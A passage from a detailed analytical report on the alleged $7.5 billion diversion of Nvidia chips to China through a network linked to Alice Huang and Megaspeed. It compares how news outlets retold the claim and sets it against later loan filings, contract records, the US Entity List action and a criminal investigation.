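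| 128 servers at a Shanghai data centre, from Reuters | Up to $56,250 | Servers with eight chips each, at the value declared for financing |
| B300 server in the United States, from 茉莉聊聊天 | About $68,800 | A server with eight newer chips |

The Information's average is close to the price of a single chip and to the import value in Malaysia, but far below the value of the servers in Shanghai. At the Shanghai value of $56,250 per chip, 240,000 chips would come to $13.5 billion. The $7.5 billion therefore looks more like what the first buyers paid for chips, or an estimate based on ordinary market prices, than what customers in China paid for working machines. However, the Shanghai value may be too high, because a company that borrows against its servers benefits from a high valuation.

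A plausible price per chip gives the report only limited support. If a reporter calculated the $7.5 billion by multiplying a source's chip count by a typical price, dividing the total by the count would just return that price, and the total would add no information. If the total came from invoices and the count from elsewhere, their agreement would be some evidence that both are right. The free text of the report and the retellings don't show which happened.

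### The companies, years and rentals behind the total

It is also unclear which companies the total covers. The retellings name Century Litong, Megaspeed and Speedmatrix but give no breakdown. Adding Century Litong's purchases to Speedmatrix's known imports does not seem to produce the reported mix of chips. Bloomberg counted about 136,000 chips at Speedmatrix, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation. If The Information had included them all, at least 68,000 of its 240,000 chips, or 28 per cent, would be Blackwells, but Βλαχάκης mentions only H100s, H200s and A100s. Either The Information left out much of what Speedmatrix imported, or the description of the chips is incomplete.

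It is also unclear which companies count as part of the network. Century Huatong itself bought Nvidia chips. Shenzhen Yifeng, another company in the Century Longteng group, supplies data-centre services to the cloud business of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. According to 劉, there is no direct evidence that Shenzhen Yifeng's data centres used restricted Nvidia chips or that any went to Huawei. If the total includes purchases by companies like these, much of it has only a distant connection to Alice Huang. The same chip could also be counted twice if two of the companies bought it in turn.

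The period begins in 2023, but the retellings give no end date. H200s make up a substantial part of the total, and Nvidia began shipping them in 2024, so that part must date from that year or later. By then, according to Βλαχάκης's dates, Alice Huang was no longer Megaspeed's chief executive, though Megaspeed says she did not leave the company until August 2025. The family's connection to Century Litong's ownership was ending or had ended. The case for crediting her with those chips depends largely on the influence that The Information's sources describe, or on whatever role she still had at Megaspeed. If the period runs into 2026, the total could also include H200s sold to China under licence.

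The largest uncertainty is whether the $7.5 billion figure includes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. The headline includes the words "to China", but the free part of The Information's summary breaks off after the word "chips", before it gives a destination. Βλαχάκης writes at the start of his article that the chips went to Chinese companies, and later that Alice Huang helped get them into China. Those are different claims, because a Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia.

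YTN's account explicitly included rentals, and EconoTimes wrote that Chinese companies received the 240,000 chips "either directly or through rented computing capacity at data centres". If that reflects what The Information wrote, the $7.5 billion would be the value of the chips Chinese companies bought or used, not the amount they paid. Customers who rent computing power pay for hours of use, which over a year or two may come to much less than the price of the hardware. The figure would also count an H100 that stayed in Malaysia at the same value as one smuggled to Shanghai.

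## How Techgear and other outlets retold the report

By the afternoon of November 11, sites in several languages had repeated the $7.5 billion figure from The Information's reporting, either directly or through other outlets. Their versions therefore differ mostly because of editing and translation. Often only a verb changes, but that can change who is accused and of what.

### Techgear's article

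Christos Elpidis, who wrote Techgear's article, words the claim more strongly in some places than in others. In the headline, the relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang "allowed" the sales to China. In the summary below the headline, it "led to" them. In the body, Elpidis first writes that it "allegedly facilitated" them, then states this as fact. The sum is "at least" $7.5 billion in the body, but $7.5 billion in the headline and summary.

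Some of this unevenness was already in The Information's report, which used "enabled" in its headline and the weaker "facilitated" in its summary. Greek writers often translate "enable" as επιτρέπω, which also means "allow", so Techgear's headline may just be a translation of The Information's without the "Plus" in "$7 Billion-Plus".

Even so, a reader could take "allowed" to mean that Jensen Huang approved sales that Nvidia would otherwise have refused. Neither Βλαχάκης nor YTN describes him doing so, and he could not have authorised a restricted export, since only the US government can grant a licence.

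"Led to" goes further than either of The Information's verbs because it presents the relationship as the origin of the sales. That is hard to reconcile with Alice Huang's reported dealings with Nvidia's sales team, which began before 2023, the earliest date The Information gives for the relationship.

News writers often drop "allegedly" after the first use. Readers of the whole article may still understand that the claim is only alleged, but someone who copies only a later sentence will leave that out. This is a good reason to repeat the attribution when a claim concerns living people.

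The opening of Elpidis's article doesn't name The Information. It links to an Associated Press story from November 10, so Techgear may have got the $7.5 billion figure through the news agency. Readers who stop there won't learn that the figure comes from one publication's unnamed sources, and they may assume the Associated Press established it.

The agency's own wording a day later was more careful. *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's extramarital affair could cause collateral damage* (Boak, Bedayn and colleagues, 2026) says that Alice Huang "has allegedly fed intelligence — as well as advanced chips — to China". It describes the earlier allegations against Megaspeed as involving "a large amount" of chips and adds that the company denied them. The article's allegation about supplying chips is against Alice Huang, whereas Techgear's headline attributes the sales to a relationship and so involves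 Jensen Huang as well.

### Techblog's article an hour later

Techblog published its account at 15:54 Greek time, about an hour after Techgear. Βλαχάκης names The Information in the opening paragraph and describes its sources as people who know the case. He writes that the relationship "φέρεται να διευκόλυνε" ("allegedly facilitated") the shipment of chips worth "τουλάχιστον" ("at least") $7.5 billion. Greek journalists commonly use φέρεται να for claims they report without vouching for them. Βλαχάκης uses it again for the claim that Alice Huang helped with delayed orders, and he attributes the count of 240,000 chips to The Information's sources.

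His next sentence is less cautious. He writes that The Information "αποκάλυψε" ("revealed") this, and people usually reveal things that are true.

The headline and standfirst, which most people see first, are also less precise than the article's text. The headline describes Alice Huang as the alleged spy "πίσω από" ("behind") $7.5 billion of chips for China. The standfirst includes "allegedly", but both omit "at least". The standfirst also opens with "Jensen Huang κατάσκοπος" ("Jensen Huang spy"), which looks written for search engines. In the article itself, the person suspected of spying is Alice Huang, not Jensen Huang. *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China* (Mollman, 2026), a Newsweek timeline from November 9, notes that no public evidence had established that he knowingly acted for Chinese interests or knew of her alleged intelligence role.

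Techblog's bullet-point summary has the most cautious wording. Citing The Information, Techblog writes that the relationship "συνδέεται με" ("is linked to") the shipments, which leaves open whether it caused any of them.

### The versions compared

Techgear and Techblog published their accounts fairly late. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* appeared on November 10, the day of the original report. EconoTimes published its account of the YTN broadcast at 00:13 UTC on November 11. *Nvidia faces deepening scrutiny over China chip ties, CEO affair* (2026) appeared on ChinaTechNews.com two hours later. The table lists these accounts in order of publication, along with one from the Hong Kong site 星島頭條, which drew on Reuters.

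| Version | Source credited | Verb of causation | "At least" | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, headline | Its own reporting | "Enabled" | "$7 Billion-Plus" | China |
| The Information, summary | Its own reporting | "Facilitated" | Yes | Not in the free part |
| Tom's Hardware | The Information | Alice Huang was "reportedly instrumental in securing" the chips | "Over" | "Into China" |
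| 星島頭條 | Reuters | Alice Huang used the relationship to get the chips in | In the text, not the headline | China |
| EconoTimes | YTN, citing Reuters and The Information | The chips came "through a network linked to Alice Huang" | Yes | China in the headline, Chinese companies in the text |
| *Nvidia faces deepening scrutiny over China chip ties, CEO affair* | Unspecified "allegations" | "Aided" | Yes | China |
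| Techgear | A link to the Associated Press in the opening part | "Allowed", "led to", "allegedly facilitated" | In the text only | China |
| Βλαχάκης | The Information and its unnamed sources | "Allegedly facilitated" | In the text, not the headline or standfirst | Chinese companies, then China |

EconoTimes relied on YTN, which relied on Reuters, which relied on The Information. Because all four accounts trace back to one report, the repetition adds little to the evidence for the $7.5 billion figure.

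### Cause

The verbs differ in how much of the $7.5 billion they attribute to the relationship. Some of the chips would presumably have reached the same customers even if Jensen Huang and Alice Huang had never met. If that was true of three-quarters of them by value, the relationship would account for the remaining quarter:

$7.5 billion × 0.25 ≈ $1.9 billion

"Enabled", "allowed" and "led to" imply that the relationship accounted for the full $7.5 billion in chip sales, while "facilitated" and "aided" could describe any share of it. Estimating the actual share would require knowing which orders the relationship affected.

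Tom's Hardware, by contrast, writes in its headline that Alice Huang secured the chips "during" a three-year relationship with Jensen Huang. This wording doesn't present the relationship as the reason she obtained them, and the standfirst instead credits "complicated business moves". Many readers will still infer a causal link, since there is little other reason to mention the relationship in the headline.

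The same article states that Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang. As of November 9, he had not publicly identified her, according to Mollman. The New York Times had reported that he acknowledged to Nvidia's board a relationship with an executive whom US intelligence had linked to China. Tom's Hardware combines his public statement with the newspaper's reporting.

Calling Alice Huang an alleged spy in a headline about chips also makes two allegations look like one. According to Mollman's summary of the New York Times, the alleged intelligence operation aimed to gather information about American chips and potentially to get Nvidia to push for greater Chinese access to US technology. Buying chips for a network of companies is a different activity, which she could have done for profit without spying for anyone. The espionage allegation could also be true even if she had no effect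 on sales. China has called the espionage allegations unsubstantiated and an attempt to smear the country.

### Amount and type of chips

Techgear's headline omits "at least" from "at least $7.5 billion", which makes a minimum look like a total. The headline therefore overstates how precise the figure is, though it doesn't exaggerate the amount. Later evidence of a higher total would contradict a claim of $7.5 billion but would be consistent with a claim of at least that much.

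Tom's Hardware changes "at least" to "over", which makes almost no practical difference. Its headline mentions 240,000 GPUs, while the summary below it mentions "thousands". Both are literally true, but "thousands" gives a poor idea of the scale.

The outlets also describe the chips differently. Techblog refers to about 240,000 "restricted" chips, Tom's Hardware calls them "banned", and EconoTimes calls them "high-performance" and omits "about" from the number. "Banned" is too strong for any chips that a permitted owner kept in Malaysia, and "high-performance" leaves out their legal status, although EconoTimes mentions US restrictions elsewhere.

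Some articles also mention Nvidia's stock market losses near the claim. *Nvidia faces deepening scrutiny over China chip ties, CEO affair* opens with a loss of about $430 billion in market value over two trading sessions. The fall shows that investors were worried, but it isn't evidence for The Information's figure. According to Βλαχάκης, the shares fell more than 4 per cent on November 9, the day before the report, and another 5 per cent on November 10. Investors were also reacting to Jensen Huang's admission and the board's investigation.

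### Destination

Tom's Hardware is the most definite about where the chips went. It calls them "imports" and says Alice Huang helped move them "into China". This wording means the chips physically entered the country, which excludes chips that stayed in Malaysia while Chinese customers rented time on them.

The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES avoids the problem in its headline, which describes Alice Huang as involved in $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip transactions (交易) without giving a destination. That wording covers purchases anywhere in the network, but it omits "at least", as Techgear's headline does.

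Βλαχάκης describes the chips' destination in several ways. He writes that they are "για την Κίνα" ("for China") in his headline and that they go to "κινεζικές εταιρείες" ("Chinese companies") in his first paragraph. He then uses a subheading to introduce an explanation of how Nvidia's chips reached China, as if their arrival were settled. "Chinese companies" is the safest wording because it leaves the chips' location open.

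EconoTimes, though three steps removed from the original, was the most open that it was unclear how much hardware physically reached China. It also pointed out that the broadcast gave no basis for the suspicion that Alice Huang was a spy. Both warnings were online more than twelve hours before Techgear published.

But the headline has no such warning, and the first sentence describes the chips as reaching Chinese companies "despite U.S. export controls". That wording is misleading for rented computing power, which the controls generally permitted at the time, though it would be fair for hardware sent to China without a licence.

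### Denials

Several outlets printed denials near the claim, but these were mostly about other allegations. Βλαχάκης and Mollman cite the Nvidia board's statement about national security and company secrets. The board issued it two days before The Information's report, and it does not address chip shipments.

Boak and colleagues report a denial from Megaspeed that is closer to the subject, since it concerns the alleged routing of chips to Chinese users. But Megaspeed was responding to the US Commerce Department's scrutiny in 2025, not to the $7.5 billion figure. Readers could easily mistake either statement for a reply to The Information. EconoTimes avoided giving that impression by stating that the broadcast included no response from Alice Huang or Nvidia.

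## Records published afterwards and how the sums compare

Between November 13 and December 2, 2026, Reuters and the New York Times published four reviews of documents about Nvidia hardware in China and at Megaspeed. The documents range from public tenders to Megaspeed's contract approvals. None of the totals measures the same thing as The Information's $7.5 billion, but together they show how much of that figure is documented.

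### Chinese projects built around Nvidia chips

Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures, and found projects and equipment deals across China worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion), according to *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion* (2026), a copy of the Reuters article on ChinaTechNews.com. Developers had designed the projects around H100, H200 and H800 chips. The buyers included universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments.

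Much of the $3.2 billion is for buildings and power systems rather than chips, and the total includes plans and signed contracts as well as finished installations. A data centre in the north-western province of Gansu, for example, expected to install thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but it is unclear whether they arrived. Some other sites were already running restricted processors. If developers had spent the whole sum on chips at The Information's average price of $31,250, they would have bought about 102,000, so the real number must be well below that.

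Tenders and disclosures mainly show what public bodies and listed companies buy, so one network could have supplied more than twice the value that Reuters found across all of China. A private company can order servers, or rent them abroad, without publishing a notice. The Information's figure may also include chips that never entered China.

Reuters reported no link between these projects and Megaspeed or Alice Huang. Restricted Nvidia chips therefore seem to have reached China through other channels too, so finding some in a Chinese data centre is not enough to connect them to her.

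### Servers in Chinese loan filings

China's central bank runs a registry of equipment that companies have used to secure loans and other financing. Reuters went through dozens of its filings and found that businesses with ties to Alice Huang's family and associates had raised money against up to 764 servers and modules worth $270 million, plus $31 million of networking equipment.

Two companies account for the 764 machines. Century Litong leased up to 512 servers under five arrangements between May and December 2024, with a declared value of 1.42 billion yuan, or about $200 million. Wuhu Century Longteng, a data-centre operator, pledged 252 computing modules to Ping An Bank in April 2026 for a loan of $70 million. Reuters appears to have reached its $270 million total by counting the loan as the value of the modules. Banks usually lend less than their collateral is worth, so the modules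 may be worth more.

The "up to" may allow for machines that appear in more than one filing. One deal covers 128 servers at up to $450,000 each, or up to $57.6 million in total. In another, an arm of the Chinese aviation and defence group AVIC financed 128 servers worth $57 million. These could be two batches of the same model, or one batch that Century Litong financed twice.

Reuters cautions that the filings do not establish that the servers contained prohibited chips, or when and how they entered China. However, one entry lists 1,024 GPUs with a combined computing power of "989 PFLOPs", or about 966 trillion operations per second for each chip. Nvidia rates the H100, H200 and H800 at 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The H20, which Nvidia could sell in China without a licence in 2024, reaches only 148 trillion. The servers therefore probably contained one of the three stronger chips. If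 they were H800s, distributors could have brought them in lawfully before October 2023.

The filings probably miss some of the equipment, because a company that pays cash for a server has no loan to register. An inventory for the Shanghai data centre where Century Litong kept many of its servers supports this. It lists more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 network cards. Servers for AI training commonly have one such card per GPU, so 10,000 cards would be enough for about 1,250 eight-GPU servers, more than twice the 512 in the leases. Some of the cards could be spares or belong to other companies at the site.

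The New York Times used filings from the same central bank and also identified the chips. It found nearly 400 servers at three companies in Shanghai, Anhui and Inner Mongolia connected to Alice Huang and her family, according to *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), The Straits Times' reprint of the New York Times article. The filings describe the machines as "AI high-performance servers" or "modules", without mentioning Nvidia, and give their serial numbers, which the reporters looked up on the websites of the manufacturers, Supermicro and the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. Most of the servers contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwell chips.

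Of the later counts, only this one places specific restricted models at named companies in China. But a manufacturer's website shows only what was in a server when it left the factory, and a loan filing shows only what the borrower told its lender. A borrower could pledge a machine it did not have, though that would mean deceiving its bank.

The H100 and H200 servers went to Wuhu Century Longteng, which Kang Wei chaired until 2024, and to Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng. Many of the filings predate President Trump's December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales. Supermicro denied doing business with any of the three companies, and Gigabyte told the newspaper it was looking into the matter. Nvidia did not respond, and the newspaper could not reach Alice Huang.

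Wuhu Century Longteng appears in both reviews, so the 252 modules that Reuters found may be among the New York Times' servers. Together the two reviews identified at least 764 machines, if the counts overlap completely, and at most about 1,160, if they don't overlap. At eight chips each, that is 6,100 to 9,300 chips, or 2.5 to 3.9 per cent of the 240,000 that The Information's sources described.

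### Alibaba's advance payments

Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, was one of Megaspeed's main customers. They signed a service agreement in January 2024, and on June 18 that year Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes these details from Bloomberg, which found them in Singapore corporate records. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement was for renting AI computing power and that the payment worked as a deposit. Companies that rent out AI chips often wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy hardware.

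The timing fits that explanation, since Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia chips began within a week. The payment was more than 80 times the cash Megaspeed held at the end of 2023. It would have covered nearly half of the roughly $1 billion in servers the New York Times first counted for the following three months.

In return, Apex received security over Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Bloomberg's records mention shares in the subsidiary. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) describes a pledge of specified computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights, under an agreement also dated June 18, 2024. The pledge was still active on November 11, 2026. It gave Apex a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations, which is different from buying it.

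Reuters reported that Apex had paid a much larger sum, about $4.2 billion, in advance for computing capacity in South-East Asia. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) attributes this figure to one person familiar with the deals and adds that the money went to Megaspeed and other companies. The $4.2 billion is therefore less well documented than the $474 million, and perhaps only part of it went to Megaspeed.

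These payments lend some support to the short seller Culper Research's allegation that Alibaba financed Megaspeed's purchases through Apex, but not to Culper's separate allegation of smuggling. Alibaba says that Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions".

### Megaspeed's contract approvals

The largest of the later sums is the $13.3 billion that Reuters found in Megaspeed's internal records, which cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. Many of the approvals are for things other than Nvidia hardware, although *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), AsiaOne's reprint of the Reuters article, describes them as contracts for Nvidia hardware. The reprint's headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The Straits Times carried a companion list of the largest entries, which can be grouped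 roughly as follows.

| Type of entry | Approximate sum | Largest items |
|---|---|---|
| Computing services and deposits, mostly with Apex | $5.6 billion | Refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion, and a $1.1 billion agreement for extra capacity |
| Hardware orders from suppliers | $2.6 billion | $804 million of Blackwell systems, and about $1.6 billion of H100 and H200 servers |
| Data-centre leases and proposals | $1.9 billion | $897 million for 96 megawatts over seven years, and a proposed $781 million facility |
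| Deals between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries | $0.3 billion | About $300 million of cloud-services agreements |

The four groups add up to about $10.4 billion of the $13.3 billion, and smaller entries presumably make up the rest. Only about a fifth of the total is identifiable as hardware orders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, notes that the total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, so it does not measure completed sales or revenue.

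The list shows some of the overlaps. Megaspeed ordered 2,248 H200 servers for $547 million from Aivres, the California company that supplied most of its hardware. A $445 million agreement with Apex also covers 2,248 "computing modules". The identical number suggests that Megaspeed bought the servers to rent to Apex. If so, the same machines count twice, as a purchase and as a rental.

The same seems to have happened with newer equipment. In July 2025 Megaspeed ordered 249 GB300 Blackwell modules from Aivres for $804 million, or about $3.2 million each. That is far too much for a server with eight chips but plausible for a rack of 72, the form in which Nvidia offers its largest GB300 systems. Nvidia rates such a rack at 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers:

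249 × 180 = 44,820 petaflops

The $1.1 billion agreement for extra capacity, listed among Apex's deals, is for exactly 44,820 petaflops. If both entries refer to the same racks, those racks account for $1.9 billion of the total, although Megaspeed was to pay $804 million for them.

According to Radar Digital, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sales list in June 2025. Megaspeed placed the GB300 order with Aivres a month later. The order's price is close to the $787 million of imports that Bloomberg found after the ban, and the two may cover the same equipment. Aivres did not respond to Reuters. Nvidia told Reuters that it had no plans to sell to Aivres and was finishing its checks on the company.

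Reuters could not establish which of the 110 deals went ahead, who used the equipment or whether anyone had obtained the export licences that some deals may have required. The records do not show hardware reaching China and do not reveal whether Chinese companies used it remotely. Megaspeed and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions, but Megaspeed has previously denied wrongdoing.

### All the sums together

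The table lists the sums in the order in which they became public, starting with those from before The Information's report.

| Amount | What it counts | Period | Place | Type of source | Does it show arrival in China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | Servers with restricted Nvidia chips | June 2024 to June 2025 | Malaysia | New York Times, from import records | No |
| $4.6 billion or more | Nvidia hardware with about 136,000 GPUs | From June 2024 | Mainly Malaysia | Bloomberg, from trade records | No |
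| Over $43 billion | Nvidia revenue allegedly linked to smuggling | Fiscal 2026 | Worldwide revenue | Allegation by the short seller Culper Research | No |
| At least $4.8 billion | Equipment containing Nvidia chips | June 2024 to February 2026 | Malaysia | New York Times, from import records | No |
| $787 million | Megaspeed's imports after Nvidia's ban | From mid-2025 | South-East Asia | Bloomberg, from trade records | No |
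| At least $7.5 billion | About 240,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s | From 2023 | China, possibly including rentals abroad | The Information, from unnamed people | Alleged, without published documents |
| $3.2 billion | Projects built around Nvidia chips, including buildings and plans | Current and planned projects | All of China | Reuters, from tenders, contracts and disclosures | For some projects |
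| Up to $474 million | Apex's advance payment to Megaspeed | June 2024 | Singapore and Malaysia | Bloomberg, from corporate records | No |
| About $4.2 billion | Apex's advance payments to Megaspeed and others | Unclear | South-East Asia | Reuters, from one unnamed person | No |
| $270 million, plus $31 million of networking equipment | Up to 764 servers and modules | May 2024 to April 2026 | China, much of it in Shanghai | Reuters, from central-bank filings | Yes for much of the equipment, but not that the chips were restricted |
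| $13.3 billion | 110 contract approvals, including deposits, leases and loans | 2024 and 2025 | South-East Asia | Reuters, from internal records | No |
| No sum given | Nearly 400 servers with H100, H200 or Blackwell chips | Many filings from before December 2025 | Shanghai, Anhui and Inner Mongolia | New York Times, from central-bank filings and serial numbers | Yes, according to the filings |

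Adding up the first column would count much of the same business several times, most clearly Apex's payments. Its two large deposits in Megaspeed's records and its June 2024 payment total about $4.1 billion, so they probably make up most of the $4.2 billion. Megaspeed may then have used the money to buy the servers in the Malaysian import records. If so, the same dollars appear in the table as a deposit, a contract and imported hardware.

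Megaspeed's contract approvals and Bloomberg's trade records also seem to describe largely the same equipment. The two large deposits cover 615 and 440 systems at about $3.45 million each, which again suggests racks of 72 chips, or about 76,000 Blackwell chips in all. The listed orders for H100 and H200 servers cover 6,516 machines with about 52,000 chips. The total would be 128,000 chips, or 146,000 if the 249 GB300 racks were additional. Bloomberg counted about 136,000, more than half of them Blackwells. This comparison is rough because amendments may cover the same systems and Megaspeed may not have received everything it ordered.

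The $13.3 billion is not a rival estimate to the $7.5 billion either. The largest items in Megaspeed's records are for Blackwell systems, while The Information's figure, as others describe it, consists of H100s, H200s and a smaller number of A100s. Only the H100 and H200 orders are directly comparable:

| H100 and H200 orders | Servers | Price | Price per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2,362 | $578 million | About $244,700 |
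| H200 | 2,248 | $547 million | About $243,300 |
| H100 | 1,088 | $265 million | About $243,600 |
| H200, after an amendment | 818 | $199 million | About $243,300 |
| Total | 6,516 | $1.59 billion | About $243,900 |

These orders amount to about 21 per cent of the $7.5 billion. If The Information's sources counted these orders in that total, about $5.9 billion of chips must have come from elsewhere.

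These orders and the Chinese loan filings account for at most about 61,000 chips, or roughly a quarter of the 240,000. Bloomberg's trade records allow for a slightly higher total. If fewer than half of the 136,000 chips in those records were older models, Megaspeed could have imported up to 68,000 older chips, which would raise the documented share to about a third. Most of those chips would have gone to Malaysia.

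No published record supports the remaining two-thirds or more of the figure, which is based only on the account of The Information's unnamed sources. The lack of records doesn't rule out these sales, because the registry covers only financed equipment and people who smuggle chips have good reason to avoid leaving records.

### Pricing chips or whole servers

Holding 240,000 chips would take 30,000 servers. Those servers would come to $13.5 billion at the value declared for some of the servers in Shanghai, but only about $7.3 billion at the roughly $244,000 each that Megaspeed agreed to pay Aivres. The $13.5 billion is close to the $13.3 billion in Megaspeed's contract approvals, but this is a coincidence and does not confirm either figure.

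The Aivres price, which includes the rest of the server, works out to about $30,500 per chip, close to The Information's average of $31,250. The average therefore doesn't show whether the $7.5 billion covers chips alone or complete servers bought early in the supply chain.

The choice of price also affects the comparison with the loan filings. The $270 million of servers and modules is 3.6 per cent of $7.5 billion by value, but the 764 machines are only 2.5 per cent of 30,000 by number. The share is higher by value because Century Litong's servers have a higher declared price than The Information's average implies. The number of machines is the better basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on a borrower's valuation, although it is less reliable if any of the 252 modules are racks, which hold far more than eight chips each.

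### Nvidia's reported revenue from China

Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025 gives its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, as $10.3 billion in fiscal 2024 and $17.1 billion in fiscal 2025. The two years ran from late January 2023 to late January 2025, so they cover the start of The Information's period. The $7.5 billion equals about 27 per cent of the combined $27.4 billion, which would be a very large business for a network of companies little known outside the industry.

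Nvidia reported revenue by billing location, so chips that Aivres bought in California would not normally count as Chinese revenue, even if somebody later moved them to Shanghai. The Chinese total would include A800s that Nvidia sold to a distributor in China, along with gaming chips and the weaker AI chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell. The network could have handled billions of dollars' worth of hardware without changing that total, so the comparison does not show that 27 per cent of Nvidia's Chinese revenue came from the network.

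This also helps explain why Nvidia's statements about its position in China differ from outside estimates. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that its market share there had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, and in August 2026 Nvidia reported that it was effectively shut out of the country's data-centre market. Yet *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion* reports that the research firm IDC estimated Nvidia's share of AI accelerators shipped in China at 34 per cent in the first half of 2026. Nvidia was describing its ability to compete and sell directly, while IDC's estimate could include chips that reached customers through resellers, whether or not they had entered the country lawfully.

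## Whether the chips reached China and whether the relationship led to the sales

By early December 2026, there was better evidence about where the hardware the network bought was located than about why Nvidia and its partners had supplied it. Even an exact total for its purchases would not answer either question.

### Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre

Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a longer copy of the article, names the site as the Yangtze River Delta Project and describes the loan documents that mention the hardware.

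One of the companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, borrowed 96 million yuan ($14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank and offered hardware at the site as collateral. Documents sent to Chinese regulators in November 2026 give the serial number of a GB300 NVL72, a rack about two metres tall that holds 72 Blackwell chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Jensen Huang once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle. The other company, Shanghai Kezhan, has a parent in Tokyo. When Shanghai Kezhan borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency, it described a GB200 server at the site.

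If the filings are accurate, somebody very probably broke US export rules. Exporters have always needed a licence to ship these Blackwell systems to China, and President Trump has said he does not want them to go there. By contrast, an H800 in Shanghai might have arrived lawfully before October 2023, and an H200 might have come under a licence after January 2026.

The evidence for the GB300 rack is stronger than the evidence for the GB200 server, which is based on the borrower's own description. Bloomberg traced the rack to Gigabyte, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Gigabyte is one of the two manufacturers whose servers the New York Times found at companies connected to Alice Huang and her family.

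It is less clear whether Alice Huang had anything to do with the rack. Data centres often rent space to companies that bring their own machines, and Shuoyao pledged this one. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", which confirms that the two companies did business but not that Megaspeed supplied the rack.

The timing also makes her involvement uncertain. Manufacturers began shipping GB300 racks in mid-2025, when Nvidia had just stopped sales to Megaspeed and Alice Huang was, by the company's account, about to leave. Megaspeed did order 249 GB300 modules in July 2025, but from Aivres, so the order probably didn't include a Gigabyte rack.

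The two loans total about $27 million, less than half of 1 per cent of The Information's $7.5 billion figure. The $14 million loan is more than four times what Megaspeed agreed to pay Aivres per GB300 module, so Shuoyao probably pledged other equipment too. The retellings of The Information's report also don't mention Blackwells. The filings are good evidence that restricted chips reached a site with ties to Alice Huang, but those chips may not be part of the $7.5 billion.

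### The Entity List additions

The Commerce Department's action of November 23 covered seven companies. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) gives their names from the published rule: Megaspeed, Apex and Swiftdata, listed in Singapore; Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International, listed in Malaysia; and Megaspeed's company listed in Thailand.

*Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) describes the listing as barring Megaspeed from US-made semiconductors. Exporters may still apply for a licence, but the Commerce Department will presume that it should refuse. The licence requirement also applies to everything else that US export rules cover, including much ordinary equipment and software.

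The government's stated reason for listing the companies is a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorised uses or users. Under the export regulations, officials can list a company if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe it has been involved in harmful activity, is involved now, or poses a significant risk of involvement. They used the last ground. As Bot Mutiny points out, the rule does not state that any diversion took place. Officials may have lacked evidence of a completed diversion, or they may have wanted to avoid an accusation that could complicate a criminal case.

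A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and the Treasury where appropriate, decides on such listings. It doesn't have to notify companies or invite comments beforehand. The listing therefore shows what US officials suspect, but nobody outside the government has been able to test their evidence.

Apex's inclusion on the list is unusual because it was a customer that bought computing power from Megaspeed. The rule gives the same reason for all seven companies, with no separate explanation for Apex. One possible concern is that Apex has a claim on Speedmatrix's equipment, which could let restricted hardware pass to a subsidiary of a Chinese company even if the hardware never left Malaysia.

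### The criminal investigation

The US investigation began before most of the press coverage. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department on November 17, the Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce opened a case in 2024, after its monitoring for diverted semiconductors turned up suspicious activity. The Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation after the check at Megaspeed in June 2025.

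The statement promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether any occurred. It announced no charges and gave no number or value of chips, as *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) notes. A week later, Bot Mutiny had found no reports of charges against Megaspeed.

Accounts differ on how the case moved between the departments. According to 黃, the New York Times reported on November 9 that Commerce had halted its investigation in 2025 and passed it to the Justice Department. This followed contact between Nvidia's general counsel and the investigators, in which the lawyer said senior Commerce officials had agreed. Commerce officials responded that their superiors had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered in the case. The joint statement describes the handover as a normal next step. It was meant to correct "inaccurate information"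 in public reporting but does not identify the reports.

If Nvidia did influence the handover, that could help explain why the government had reached no public conclusion after two years, but it would not show where the chips went. Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24 that investigations into Megaspeed and talks with the US authorities were continuing.

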